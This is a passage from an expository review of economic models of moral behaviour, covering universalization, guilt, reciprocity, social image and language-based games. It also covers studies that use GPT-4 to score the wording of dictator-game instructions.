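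A k of 0.1 is also too low for anyone to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma above, where cooperation requires a k of at least 1/4. The evidence supports universalization as a small addition to other motives, not as the main reason people cooperate or share.

### Spite, morality and rejected offers

In the ultimatum game, universalization gives people a reason to accept low offers, because everyone would end up with less if everyone rejected them. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe's model combines a weight k on universalization with a dislike of being behind (or spite). As long as k is below 1, only spiteful people in the model reject positive offers.

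This result is stricter than Alger and Weibull's remark in the 2012 working paper that homo moralis "may reject" positive offers. Someone with k = 1 and no spite might reject one, but only because they give no weight to the money they actually receive.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe also find that morality makes spiteful people more demanding, as long as they aren't too spiteful. Suppose the sum is $10 and utility rises in proportion to money. A responder who would themselves offer at least as much as they demand accepts an offer if it is at least

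10α/(1 − k + 2α)

With α = 0.5, this minimum is $2.50 for someone with no morality and $3.33 for someone with k = 0.5.

This increase depends on how the function is set up. A higher k reduces the weight on the money the responder gets but not the weight on the dislike of being behind, so spite counts for relatively more. If k reduced both weights equally, the minimum would stay at $2.50. The responder with the higher k cares less about the $3 but hasn't come to think that rejecting the offer is right.

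Universalization is the only moral motive in the model, so the theorem can't rule out that people reject offers because they want to follow a norm or a personal standard. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe acknowledge that morality is broader than universalization.

The best evidence offered for the model is a finding by Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2014) that responders who demand high offers in the ultimatum game include both people who give nothing in the dictator game and people who give half. If people rejected offers only to enforce fairness, we would expect the generous people to be the demanding ones. The model can explain those who give nothing as very spiteful people with moderate morality, and those who give half as mildly spiteful people with strong morality.

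However, the model predicts the amounts poorly. Using estimates for 96 of Van Leeuwen and Alger's subjects, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe predict that the average responder will demand about 3% of the money. In the 2014 study, responders demanded 33%. The prediction may be low partly because people rejected few offers in the Tilburg games, where 81% accepted even a split of 85 to 15.

Studies of norm-following give them mixed support. They cite Kimbrough and Vostroknutov for a positive correlation between following norms and rejecting offers, but that correlation was only 0.03 in the traffic-light experiment. A newer study by Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025) did find that people who scored higher on two measures of morality demanded more, but this fits both accounts.

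Universalization does help explain why people's rejections depend on what they would have offered themselves. People who would offer $3 but reject anything below $4 would get nothing when playing against a copy of themselves, so universalizing gives them a reason to accept offers they would have made. Çelen and colleagues (2017) found that responders do reject offers more often when they would have offered more themselves. This could also help explain why people reject an 8-2 split more often when the proposer could have offered 5-5, since many responders would have offered 5-5 themselves.

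### What counts as doing the same

The question "What if the other player did the same?" has a clear answer only when both players face the same choice. A responder can't do the same as a proposer, so in these models people choose for both roles before they know which one they will have. Van Leeuwen and Alger built this into their experiment, but they cite evidence that uncertainty about roles itself makes people less selfish. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe suggest that people who already know their role may still imagine having had the other one. That is plausible in a laboratory, where roles are assigned at random, but less so for a landlord and a tenant.

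Even with identical players, the answer depends on how we describe the strategy. Alger and Weibull discuss a game in which two people get nothing if they choose the same option. If they choose differently, the one who picks the first option gets 2 and the other gets 1. Someone with k = 1 tosses a coin, because that earns the most against a copy of themselves, 0.75 on average. If everyone in a country picks the first option, a selfish visitor would pick the second, earning 1 and giving the host 2. The moral visitor still tosses a coin, so half the time both get nothing, and the hosts would rather meet the selfish visitor.

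The visitor could solve the problem by suggesting that they toss a coin to decide who is player 1 and who is player 2. "Pick the first option if you are player 1 and the second if you are player 2" is a single strategy that both can follow. It earns each of them 1.5 on average, twice what a moral person can achieve when strategies can't mention roles. An economist has to decide which strategies to allow before looking at people's choices, or the model could fit almost any behavior.

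If payoffs are amounts of money, homo moralis also fails to explain several of the experimental results that social preferences could not explain. When a lie pays both people more whether or not anyone believes it, it also pays more if everyone tells it, so homo moralis tells it whatever their k. Kant, who inspired the model, condemned even well-meant lies. Giving dictators the option to take money changes neither the real nor the imagined payoffs of their other choices, so the model wrongly predicts that it will not stop them from giving.

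The same is true of wording. Calling a gift "boosting" the recipient doesn't change any payoff, so it cannot affect a dictator with this utility function. In a prisoner's dilemma, a friendlier name could still change what players expect of each other. But in the game at the start of this section, it takes more morality to cooperate with someone who is more likely to cooperate. A name that made players expect more cooperation would therefore make homo moralis less likely to cooperate, whereas people in the experiments cooperated more under the name "Community game".

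## Guilt, reciprocity and image as parts of utility

Homo moralis considers what would happen if others acted the same way, but gives no weight to what they expected or will think afterwards. In most of the other models so far, people likewise use beliefs only to predict what will happen. But people feel guilty about disappointing a friend who was counting on them, and often behave better when someone is watching. To represent these motives, economists have made utility depend directly on beliefs.

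### How beliefs enter utility

In 1989 John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which utility depends on beliefs as well as on what the players do. In their first example, a woman can send a man flowers or chocolates. He likes either gift, and she enjoys surprising him, so she wants to send the one she thinks he doesn't expect. She can't settle on either gift in equilibrium, because he would then expect it, so she has to choose at random. If each gift had a fixed utility, she could always pick one that was at least as good as the other and wouldn't need to randomize.

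*Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) surveys the many models that followed, including models of guilt, disappointment, anger and anxiety. In the 1989 version of the theory, utility could depend only on players' beliefs before the game began. In 2009, Battigalli and Dufwenberg extended the theory to beliefs that change during play. Models of reciprocity and image need this extension because people judge each other by what they do.

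### The cost of letting someone down

Suppose a traveller takes a taxi in a foreign country and will never see the driver again. She has M dollars in her wallet and gives a tip of t, while the driver expects τ. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's example, her utility is

(M − t) − θ · max(τ − t, 0)

where θ is her sensitivity to guilt. Each dollar she holds back from the expected tip saves her a dollar but costs her θ in guilt. If θ is above 1, she tips exactly what she thinks the driver expects, and if it is below 1, she tips nothing. A traveller with a θ of 1.5 gives $5 to a driver she thinks expects $5, and $2 to one she thinks expects $2. Her options are the same in both cases, and only the driver's expectation differs.

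Guilt works similarly in a simple trust game. An investor can keep 5 or trust a trustee. The trustee then either shares, so that each gets 10, or takes 14 and leaves the investor with nothing. If the investor expected to receive E, taking the 14 gives the trustee a utility of 14 − θE. A trustee with θ = 0.6 shares if E is above 6⅔, which means the investor thought the chance of sharing was more than two thirds.

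The trustee can't observe E but can learn something about it from being trusted. An investor who wants money would trust only if E was at least 5, since staying out pays 5 for certain. A trustee who works this out and has a θ above 0.8 will share.

A promise should strengthen the effect by raising the investor's expectations. Charness and Dufwenberg tested this in 2006 by letting trustees send a message before the investor decided. Fehr and Charness report that when trustees promised to share, 79% of investors trusted them and 79% of trustees shared. Without a promise, the figures were 37% and 33%. Trustees who shared also thought investors had a higher expectation of sharing, 67% on average compared with 43% among trustees who did not share.

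These results don't prove that expectations caused the sharing, because someone who was going to share anyway may assume that the investor expected it. People may also keep promises because they feel bound by them. Vanberg tested this in 2008 by sometimes giving trustees a new partner after the messages, without telling the partner. A new partner who had received a promise from someone else might have equally high expectations, so guilt should be just as strong. Vanberg's results suggested that people also care about keeping their own word.

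To deal with the first problem, some experimenters asked one player what they expected and told the other player the answer before that player chose. Fehr and Charness cite two such studies that found more generosity towards people who expected more, and two that found no relationship. Disclosing an expectation may also give players a hint about what is normal, or make them wonder why the experimenter is telling them.

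Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) found a better way to change expectations. After an investor chose to trust a trustee, chance set the probability that the trustee would be able to share at either 5/6 or 1/6, and both players learned which. Investors should expect more money when the probability is 5/6, and trustees know it. Trustees who turned out to be able to share did so more often when the probability was 5/6, but only if they had made a promise. So people seem to feel guilty about disappointing expectations they had encouraged, which combines the two explanations.

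The simple formula also sets no limit on what others may expect. If the taxi driver expected the traveller's whole wallet, a traveller with a θ above 1 would hand it over. Battigalli and Dufwenberg acknowledge that she might instead find the driver obnoxious and enjoy giving nothing. To rule out such cases, an economist has to decide which expectations are reasonable, which requires something like a norm.

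### Returning kindness and unkindness

Guilt can explain generosity but not why people pay to hurt someone. In 1993 Matthew Rabin proposed a model of reciprocity that covers both:

u_i = π_i + θ_i · K_ij · K_ji

Here π_i is person i's money, K_ij is how kind i is to j, and K_ji is how kind j is to i, with negative values meaning unkindness. The product of K_ij and K_ji is positive when both people are kind or both are unkind, so i gains utility by treating j as j has treated i.

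Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger extended this in 2004 to games where players move in turn. In their model, a player's kindness is the amount they expect the other player to get, minus the midpoint between the most and the least they could have given. Suppose a proposer offers to keep 8 and give the responder 2, and expects the responder to accept. If the only other possible offer was 5-5, the midpoint is 3.5 and the kindness is 2 − 3.5 = −1.5. If the only other possible offer was 10-0, the midpoint is 1 and the kindness is 2 − 1 = +1.

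Accepting gives the responder 2 and the proposer 8, while rejecting gives both nothing. When the alternative was 5-5, accepting is therefore better by

2 + θ · 8 · (−1.5) = 2 − 12θ

and the responder rejects if θ is above 1/6. When the alternative was 10-0, accepting is better by 2 + 8θ, so the responder always accepts.

Reciprocity explains why responders in the ultimatum game reject an 8-2 split more often when the proposer could have offered 5-5, but it can't explain every rejection. Fehr and Charness report that 44% of responders rejected 8-2 in that case, and 18% still did when the proposer had no choice. A proposer without a choice is neither kind nor unkind, so the responders who rejected that offer must have had another motive, such as a dislike of inequality.

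Offerman (2002) tested whether intentions matter by having either a person or a random device make a choice that helped or hurt the subject. The subject could then give up one unit of money to raise or lower the other player's payoff by four. After a hurtful choice, 83% of subjects retaliated if a person had made it, but only 17% did if the device had. After a helpful choice, 75% returned the favour if a person had made it and 50% if the device had, a difference that was not statistically significant in this small experiment.

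Other studies have also found that people respond more reliably to unkindness than to kindness. Gneezy and List (2006) surprised workers with much more than the advertised wage. Output rose by 27% in the first 90 minutes, but after three hours it was almost the same as other workers' output. This may be partly because extra money does not always seem kind. In an experiment by Kube, Maréchal and Puppe (2012), a thermos worth €7 raised productivity by about a quarter, while €7 in cash raised it by only 5%.

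Guilt and reciprocity make opposite predictions about how the investor's expectations affect the trustee in the trust game. If the investor expected the trustee to share, grabbing should cause more guilt, so a trustee who wants to avoid guilt is more inclined to share. But an investor who was confident of getting 10 back was taking less of a risk for the trustee's benefit, and expected the trustee to get 10 rather than 14. That makes the decision to trust less kind, so a trustee motivated by reciprocity is less inclined to share.

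### When payment spoils a good reputation

Image concerns are about what others will think. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, combine them with the direct reasons for doing something good. A person chooses a contribution a to maximize

(v_a + v_y · y) · a − C(a) + μ_a · E(v_a | a, y) − μ_y · E(v_y | a, y)

The first two terms are the direct benefit. The person values contributing for its own sake at v_a per unit and a dollar at v_y, receives a payment of y per unit contributed, and bears a cost C(a). The last two terms are the reputational benefit. E(v_a | a, y) is observers' estimate of the person's altruism, given the contribution and the payment, and E(v_y | a, y) is their estimate of the person's greed. The weights μ_a and μ_y are larger when more people can see the choice. By contrast, a donor who feels only a warm glow gets the same satisfaction whether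 or not anyone knows about the contribution.

In this model, paying people can make them give less. Suppose 100 people decide whether to give blood, and giving has a disutility of 10 units for each of them. Only the third group in the table cares about money, which it values at one unit of utility per dollar. Ignore the greed term, and suppose the value of a person's image equals the average altruism (v_a in the table) of everyone who makes the same choice.

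| Group | Number of people | v_a | Gives without payment? | Gives for $11? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very altruistic | 20 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Mildly altruistic | 50 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Interested in money | 30 | 0 | No | Yes |

Without payment, the donors' average altruism is 6.3 and everyone else's is zero. A mildly altruistic person gets 4 − 10 + 6.3 = 0.3 from giving, so they give. A payment of $11 brings in the third group. If everyone gave, the donors' average altruism would fall to 4.4, and a mildly altruistic person would get 4 − 10 + 4.4 = −1.6 from giving. They would choose not to give, even if people then thought they had no altruism. The number of donors therefore falls from 70 to 50.

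If nobody could see who gave, the same payment would raise the number of donors from 20 to 50. Payment should therefore work better in private than in public. Ariely, Bracha and Meier (2009) tested this by having people press keys to earn donations for the American Red Cross. People worked much harder when others would learn how much they had done, but Fehr and Charness report that payment crowded out this extra effort, as the theory predicts.

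Bénabou and Tirole also cite a study of voting in Switzerland, where postal voting made it easier to vote but harder to see who had voted. Turnout did not rise overall, and it fell in small communities. Bénabou and Tirole note plenty of evidence that people work harder for money, and they don't claim that incentives usually backfire.

### Hiding behind chance

*Social Image and the 50-50 Norm* (Andreoni and Bernheim, 2009) uses image to explain why many dictators give exactly half and few give slightly less. A person who cares moderately about fairness might prefer to give 40%. But if most people who care a lot about fairness give half, anyone who gives 40% reveals that they care less. They would save a little money but badly damage their reputation, so people with different attitudes to fairness all give half.

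In their experiment, dictators divided $20, and everyone learned at the end who had been paired with whom and how much each person received. But sometimes a random draw replaced the dictator's choice with a fixed amount for the recipient, either nothing or $1, and the recipient couldn't tell whether this had happened.

| | Chance never decides | Chance decides half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance would give $0 | 57% give half | 28% give half, 72% give $0 |
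| Chance would give $1 | 69% give half | just under 40% give half, about 45% give $1 |

Chance never sets the gift in the first column, so the two groups faced the same decision there, and the gap between 57% and 69% gives some idea of the noise. The changes across each row are much larger. A dictator's choice matters only when chance does not intervene, so someone who cared only about the final division of money would choose the same gift in every cell. Instead, many people gave the amount that chance might have given. The second row is especially hard to explain without image, because selfish dictators gave up an extra dollar they could have kept so that their gift would look like the result of chance.

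Image can also explain why some people in the die-under-cup task inflate their reports without claiming the highest payment. In a model by Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2018), a person who reports a number y from 0 to 5 earns y, but loses utility in proportion to how much an observer thinks they have overstated the roll. If the observer expected everyone to be honest, they would not suspect a false 5, so people would lie. If everyone reported 5, the observer would expect an average overstatement of 2.5. Someone who loses more than 2 units for each point of suspected cheating would then prefer to report 0. When people are this sensitive, every equilibrium involves some partial lies.

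The model predicts that these partial lies will disappear if the observer can see the roll, because a small lie is then as obvious as a large one. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) tested this and found that behaviour shifted towards telling either the truth or the most profitable lie. In an ordinary game, what an observer learns after the last move could not affect anyone's choice.

### Not answering the door

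DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) studied the pressure to give in a door-to-door fundraising campaign. They left flyers at some homes announcing when someone would come to ask for donations. Fewer of these households opened the door, and donations fell overall. Some people who would give when asked prefer not to be asked, like the dictator-game players who pay to leave without the recipient finding out about the game.

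Fehr and Charness think the study shows that people dislike social pressure, but not necessarily that they care about their image. Refusing someone face to face is unpleasant even for people who don't care what the other person thinks of them. A later study by DellaVigna and colleagues (2017) is better evidence of image concerns, because the visitors asked for no money. Some flyers announced only a survey, while others added that it would ask whether people had voted. Fehr and Charness report that households were 20 percentage points less likely to open the door if they knew about the voting question. A non-voter who opened it would have had to lie or admit to not voting.

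### Keeping up appearances to oneself

Bénabou and Tirole suggest that the observer in their formula can also be the decision-maker at a later time. People may forget why they did something but remember what they did, so they can act generously now to think well of themselves later. This concern for self-image could affect choices even in an anonymous experiment.

The best-known evidence comes from Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007). Dictators chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for the other person, and $5 for each, and 74% chose the equal split. Other dictators saw only their own payoffs of $6 and $5. The other person's payoffs were either the same as before or swapped, in which case taking $6 was best for both. Dictators could find out by clicking a button, at no cost. When the payoffs were the same as before, only half of the dictators clicked and only 37.5% chose the equal split. Self-image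 could explain this, because a person who takes the $6 without looking can later believe it may have done no harm.

Later research makes this explanation less convincing. In a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues (2023), hiding the information reduced generous choices only from 57% to 41%. Much of the ignorance also seems to have been just a failure to click. Grossman (2014) found that about 45% of people stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the payoffs, but only 3% did when they had to click to avoid learning them.

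Exley and Kessler (2023) asked people to divide money between two strangers, so that no choice could make them look selfish. If people avoided information only to protect their self-image, they should have stopped avoiding it in this setting. But only 14% to 34% of the avoidance disappeared, depending on the study. Most of it seems to come from inattention, confusion or reluctance to choose between two people, and self-image seems to explain a fairly small part.

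### Moral labels without an audience

If people do what seems right only to look good, calling an option "fair" should have much more effect when others can see the choice. Capraro, Jordan and Tappin (2020) tested this with 3,610 people in *Does observability amplify sensitivity to moral frames?* In the first study's trade-off game, the chooser got 13 cents either way and decided whether the other two people each got 13 cents or one got 23 and the other 13. A second, larger study used smaller sums. The instructions called the equal division "fair" for some participants and gave both options neutral names for others.

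All participants then played a trust game as trustees. Some knew that the investor would see their earlier choice before deciding how much to send, so they had a financial reason to look good. The pooled estimates imply roughly these shares choosing the equal division:

| | Neutral names | Equal division called "fair" |
|---|---|---|
| Choice private | 45% | 59% |
| Investor sees the choice | 42% | 61% |

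The label raised the share by about 14 percentage points in private and 19 in public, so the private effect was 74% as large as the public one. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, except in the second study among participants who had answered every comprehension question correctly. An audience may therefore strengthen the effect somewhat, but most of the effect occurred without one. Neither option paid the chooser more, so the design also avoids a weakness of Capraro and Rand's experiments.

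Reputation could still be part of the explanation. People who are used to being watched may respond to moral labels out of habit, even when nobody can see them. But such a habit is hard to distinguish from a personal norm, and if someone follows it in private at a cost, their utility function needs a term that does not depend on an actual audience.

Visibility can strongly affect how much people give, even if it adds little to the effect of a label. In a public-goods experiment by Rege and Telle (2004), people contributed 34% of their money when contributions were private and 68% when each person had to count their contribution in front of the group and write it on a blackboard. Fehr and Charness conclude from the wider literature that social image can strongly affect behaviour, while the evidence for self-image is more limited. They consider guilt a plausible motive with considerable support,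 but it seems to depend on conditions such as a promise. They also note that social image can't easily explain generosity in anonymous experiments. Hiding subjects' choices even from the experimenter makes little difference in dictator, ultimatum and trust games.

### Unseen beliefs and too many equilibria

To use these models, an economist needs to know what people believe, which is harder to observe than money. Experimenters can pay subjects to guess other people's guesses. But subjects asked after the choice may report beliefs that justify what they did, and asking them before it may influence the choice. Fehr and Charness also complain that most researchers who study reciprocity decide for themselves which actions are kind instead of asking the subjects. If the subjects don't see a high wage as a kindness, their failure to work harder isn't evidence against the theory.

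Economists can avoid measuring beliefs by assuming that beliefs are correct in equilibrium, but there is often more than one equilibrium. In the ultimatum example above, a proposer who expects the responder to reject 8-2 is in effect choosing to give the responder nothing. The kindness of the offer then falls from −1.5 to −2.5, and the responder rejects if θ is above 0.1 rather than 1/6. A responder with a θ of 0.12 accepts if the proposer expected acceptance and rejects if the proposer expected rejection, so either belief can turn out to be correct. Rabin's model also has some odd equilibria, such as one in which the proposer makes an unfair offer knowing that the responder will reject it, because the proposer sees the coming rejection as hostile and wants to retaliate.

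Image models are often limited to one kind of game as well. Andreoni and Bernheim's is about dividing a sum of money, and Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's is about reporting a private number. Neither can be used to predict how much a person will lie from their concern for looking fair. Battigalli and Dufwenberg sketch a more general function, in which people gain utility when observers think they have behaved well and lose it when observers think they have behaved badly. But an economist has to specify which actions count as good or bad in each game before using the function to make predictions.

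## Utility over descriptions, and measuring the moral weight of words

Models of guilt, reciprocity and image let utility depend on beliefs, but not on words. Under these models, calling a gift "boosting" the recipient should make no difference if the dictator's options and everyone's beliefs stay the same. In *Language-based Games* (2013), Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass proposed a more general approach in which utility depends on how a person describes what happens. Other researchers have since tried to put numbers on such descriptions, most recently by asking language models how positive or negative an action is.

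### From a language to a utility function

To set up a language-based game, an economist first chooses a language, which is a set of statements that can be true or false, plus the longer statements we can build from them with "and", "not" and "believes". The economist then lists the situations. A situation is a consistent description of which statements in the language are true and which are false. If the only statements are "it's raining" and "it's not raining", there are two situations. Finally, the economist assigns each player a utility for each situation.

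Suppose Bob wants to propose to Alice, but only if it will surprise her. The language needs two statements, "Bob proposes" and "Alice believes that Bob will propose". Each can be true or false, so there are four situations. Bob gets a utility of 1 if he proposes when Alice doesn't expect it or waits when she does, and 0 in the other two situations.

People can prefer one situation to another only if the language used to describe them can express the difference. In a language that mentions only payoffs, a lie and a truth that pay the same count as the same situation. Adding the statement "the sender lied" to the language distinguishes them.

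Ordinary games are a special case in which the language contains only statements about which strategy each player chooses. A complete description lists one strategy per player, and utility depends on that list. Psychological games are another special case, in which the language also covers players' beliefs about strategies and about each other's beliefs. With statements such as "Alice thinks the chance that Bob will share is at least 60%", guilt can increase in steps as Alice's expectations rise. If the language has such a statement for every probability, guilt can increase smoothly, as in the usual models.

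The "language" here is the set of distinctions that matter to a person when choosing. It isn't English, since someone may know many English words that make no difference to their choices. If an economist includes the difference between "boosting" and other words for a gift in the language, the theory allows that calling a gift "boosting" could affect someone's choices, but it doesn't imply that it will.

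### A prisoner's dilemma without an equilibrium

Bjorndahl and colleagues also describe a prisoner's dilemma in which neither player wants to live up to low expectations. In the version that Capraro and colleagues give, Alice loses 6 if she defects when Bob is sure that she will. Her utilities are:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Alice defects, and Bob was not sure she would | 5 | 1 |
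| Alice defects, and Bob was sure she would | −1 | −5 |

If Bob is sure that Alice will defect, she does better by cooperating, whatever he does. If he isn't sure, she does better by defecting. The same is true of Bob.

In a Nash equilibrium, players have correct beliefs about each other. If Alice defects for certain, Bob correctly expects this, so she should cooperate instead. If she cooperates with some probability, even one in a million, Bob is no longer sure that she will defect, so she should defect every time. Alice therefore has a reason to change any strategy, including a randomized one, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

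The reason is that the loss disappears if Bob has any doubt. Suppose Alice instead loses 6 times the probability that Bob assigns to her defecting. If both players defect with probability q, defecting has an expected utility of 5 − 10q and cooperating has 3 − 3q. These are equal when q is 2/7, so it is an equilibrium for each player to defect with probability 2/7.

Bjorndahl and colleagues suggest that the fault may lie with Nash equilibrium, which does not allow for players who want to surprise each other. They also use a weaker concept, rationalizability. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a player's best choice given some beliefs, which may be wrong, as long as everyone believes that everyone is rational, believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Alice can cooperate because she thinks Bob is sure she will defect. She can believe this of a rational Bob, since he may think that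 she thinks he expects her to cooperate.

They prove that a rationalizable strategy always exists if each player's utility depends on a finite number of statements about strategies and beliefs. This guarantee is useful for one-shot games between strangers, who have no particular reason to hold correct beliefs about each other. But in this game both cooperating and defecting are rationalizable, so the theory can't predict which one players will choose until an experimenter finds out what they believe.

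### Coarse languages

A language is coarse if it has fewer descriptions than there are differences to describe. Suppose a $1 lottery ticket has a 0.00005% chance of winning $1 million, so that buying it loses 50 cents on average. In the buyer's language, every chance up to 0.01% is a "slight chance", which the buyer treats as 0.005%. The buyer therefore expects to gain $49 on average from one ticket. Two tickets cost $2 but still offer only a "slight chance", so the buyer expects to gain $48 from them. This buyer prefers one ticket to none and also to two. Someone who merely overestimated the odds of each ticket would not have both preferences.

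Coarse moral descriptions could work in the same way. Suppose a dictator with $10 gets 1 unit of utility from each dollar kept and 6 more if the description "shared equally" is true. Giving $5 yields 11 units, keeping everything yields 10, and giving $4 yields only 6. A dictator who values the description at less than 5 units keeps everything. This model reproduces the two peaks in dictators' gifts, at nothing and half, but it can't explain why some people give $2 or $3.

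### Building states from descriptions

Savage took as given both the states, such as a rotten egg, and the outcomes, such as a ruined omelet. *Language-based decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) starts from descriptions of actions and derives the states and outcomes from a person's preferences among the described actions.

Each basic action has the form do(φ), meaning "make φ true". A policy-maker might compare do(the minimum wage is $15) with doing nothing. People can also rank conditional actions, such as raising the minimum wage if the economy is healthy and otherwise doing nothing. These descriptions leave many details unspecified, such as whether businesses will close or replace workers with machines.

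Bjorndahl and Halpern prove that if a person's ranking of actions satisfies certain axioms, the person ranks them as if by expected utility, for some set of states with probabilities and utilities and some rule for filling in what each description leaves open. The rule maps each state to the "closest" one in which the description φ is true, and what counts as closest depends on the person. Two people with the same values can therefore disagree about the minimum wage because they expect different side effects.

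The main axiom, cancellation, applies to two lists of actions that lead to the same basic actions, the same number of times each, in every circumstance. Under this axiom, a person can't prefer every action on one list to its counterpart on the other. Another axiom requires the person to be indifferent between doing nothing and an action that makes something true only if it is already true.

The theorem allows a person to react differently to "every citizen must be paid at least $15 an hour" and "every business owner must pay at least $15 an hour", although the two requirements are equivalent. It shows that a theory based on descriptions can be as rigorous as Savage's. But like Savage's theorem, it doesn't identify what people care about, so it can't predict which of the two sentences they will prefer.

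### The case for language-based preferences

Capraro, Halpern and Perc used this work in 2022 to argue that economics should move from outcome-based to language-based preferences, and that the shift is already under way. They start from the experiments on honesty, added options and wording, which moral preferences can explain but social preferences can't. Language-based preferences include moral ones as a special case, in which the utility of a sentence reflects the moral value of the action it describes. They can also explain behavior unrelated to morality, such as buyers reacting more to a price rise from $3.99 to $4.00 than to one from $3.98 to $3.99.

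Economists already had general models of framing, in which utility depends on a "frame" that can be almost any feature of how a choice is presented. Capraro and colleagues accept that these models fit the experiments with a suitable choice of frames and utilities. They object that the models don't represent language, and so give researchers no reason to ask why one word affects choices differently from another.

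People seem to know that wording can affect choices. When Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales (2022) let recipients in the dictator game choose the dictator's instructions, a significant proportion picked wording that was likely to earn them more money.

The experiments strongly support the claim that utility can't depend on money alone. They give weaker support to the idea that people have preferences over language. If the word "steal" makes taking money seem more wrong, and people avoid taking it for that reason, a utility function with money and a norm score explains the choice. The word changes the norm score, so the model doesn't need to assume that people care about the word itself. To show that preferences over language explain something more, an experimenter would need to find wording that changes people's choices without changing their moral judgements.

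### Giving words a score

To predict choices from wording, researchers need to measure what the words convey. Capraro and colleagues suggested sentiment analysis, which estimates by computer how positive or negative a text is. In 2022 they knew of no study that had measured how much of people's behaviour models based on wording could explain.

An early attempt shows the difficulty. Capraro and Vanzo compared scores from SentiWordNet, a standard database of word sentiment, with ratings by 567 Americans of words used in dictator games. Capraro reports these results:

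| Word | SentiWordNet | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Donate | 0.625 | 0.355 |
| Give | 0 | 0.325 |
| Boost | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Take | 0 | −0.315 |
| Demand | −0.25 | −0.34 |
| Steal | −0.5 | −0.49 |

The database's scores for "boost" and "steal" are close to people's judgments. But it assigns the same neutral score to "give" and "take", while people consider "give" clearly positive and "take" clearly negative. Capraro thinks the scores don't account for context well enough.

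Language models can take an experiment's full instructions as input. In *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to score 61 versions of the dictator game from 12 articles. They gave it each set of instructions and asked it to imagine 1,000 people living in the country of the experiment and estimate their average rating of three actions, from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). Across the versions, the ratings averaged 2.60 for keeping everything, 5.23 for giving half and 5.37 for giving everything.

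They combined the three scores into one index of how much better the generous actions sound than the selfish one:

ΔS = S_half − S_zero, if giving everything scores no higher than giving half

ΔS = (S_half + S_all)/2 − S_zero, otherwise

The first line leaves out the option of giving everything because in that case this option pays less than giving half and sounds no better, so nobody should choose it. The prediction was that people would be more generous in versions with a higher ΔS.

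They tested this within each article, so that differences between countries or samples would not distort the comparison, and then pooled the results. A one-point increase in ΔS went with a 0.08 increase in the rate of generous behaviour (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.13), or 8 percentage points if the rate is a share of people. The estimate stayed between 0.08 and 0.09 when they changed the prompt in three ways, although in two of these checks the lower end of the interval was just above zero.

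This is evidence that GPT-4's scores contain information about behaviour that the payoffs do not, but it doesn't isolate the effect of words. Some of the 12 articles compared real with hypothetical payments, or dictators chosen by a die roll with dictators chosen through a quiz. These conditions change the facts as well as the wording, and many people think it fairer to keep money they have earned. Each article also had only a few conditions, so its separate estimate is imprecise.

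The individual scores also sometimes fail to match behaviour. Capraro and Vanzo found that people were less generous when the instructions called the generous action "boost" than when they called it "donate", but GPT-4 gave the same scores in both versions. The human raters had ranked "boost" below "donate", consistent with the behaviour. In one experiment by Dreber and colleagues, ΔS was 3.65 when dictators could give and 2.75 when they could take. The pooled estimate therefore predicts that dictators would be about 7 percentage points less generous in the taking version, but Dreber and colleagues found no such difference.

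### Emotions and norms

A word can make an action feel unpleasant or seem wrong, and a sentiment score mixes at least these two effects. Capraro separates them in his LENS model, in which Linguistic content triggers Emotions and suggests Norms, which together determine a person's Strategy. Farrow and colleagues (2018) had earlier explained the effects of words by emotions, identity, spontaneous associations and how easily people process the text. Capraro's main change is to give norms a central place.

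In 2025 he described LENS as qualitative and left the utility function for later work. One natural version would extend the norm models:

u_i(a) = v_i(π_i(a)) + λ_i · E(a, L) + γ_i · N(a, L)

Here L is the wording, E is how positive action a feels under that wording, and N is how right it seems. The weights λ_i and γ_i are how much person i cares about E and N, respectively. Changing the wording changes E and N but does not change the monetary payoffs.

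Capraro reviews evidence for each link in the model. Wording changes both what people consider right and what they think others find appropriate. Emotions also affect choices. In a study by Motro and colleagues, people who had recalled an angry experience lied more, while people who had recalled feeling guilty were more honest. But these results come from different experiments. Even if recalling guilt makes people more honest, that doesn't show that the word "steal" works by making people feel guilty. Capraro notes that researchers have hardly studied how emotions and norms interact.

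The two effects are also hard to separate. "Steal" probably makes an action both feel worse and seem more wrong, so either weight in the function could explain why people avoid the action. An experimenter could measure both reactions in the same people, or look for words that change one much more than the other. Even norms alone have unreliable effects, since reminders of them have often failed to reduce lying.

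*The Economics of Language* (Capraro, 2026) develops the theory further. According to the publisher's summary, the book combines LENS with formal modelling and presents evidence that language models can predict behaviour in economic games more accurately than outcome-based models. It has separate chapters on sentiment analysis and on what Capraro calls normative analysis, which would measure how right or wrong an action seems rather than how pleasant it sounds. In a blog post about the book, *Behavioural economics has been missing a crucial variable*, Capraro (2026) argues that economists avoided the effects of language partly because words seemed too hard to measure, and that language models have removed this obstacle.

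Beating outcome-based models is an easy test, however. When two versions of a game differ only in wording, those models predict no difference in behaviour, so any score with some relation to behaviour will do better. Human ratings of appropriateness, such as those Krupka and Weber collected, would be a harder comparison. The theory is also still at an early stage. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), which Capraro co-wrote, still lists the lack of well-developed theoretical models of wording effects as a gap.

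### Values or beliefs about others

A game's name may affect choices by changing what players expect of each other rather than what they value. Capraro and colleagues discuss a model by Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) of a prisoner's dilemma called either the "community game" or the "stock market game". The model assumes that the name changes how altruistic each player thinks the other is.

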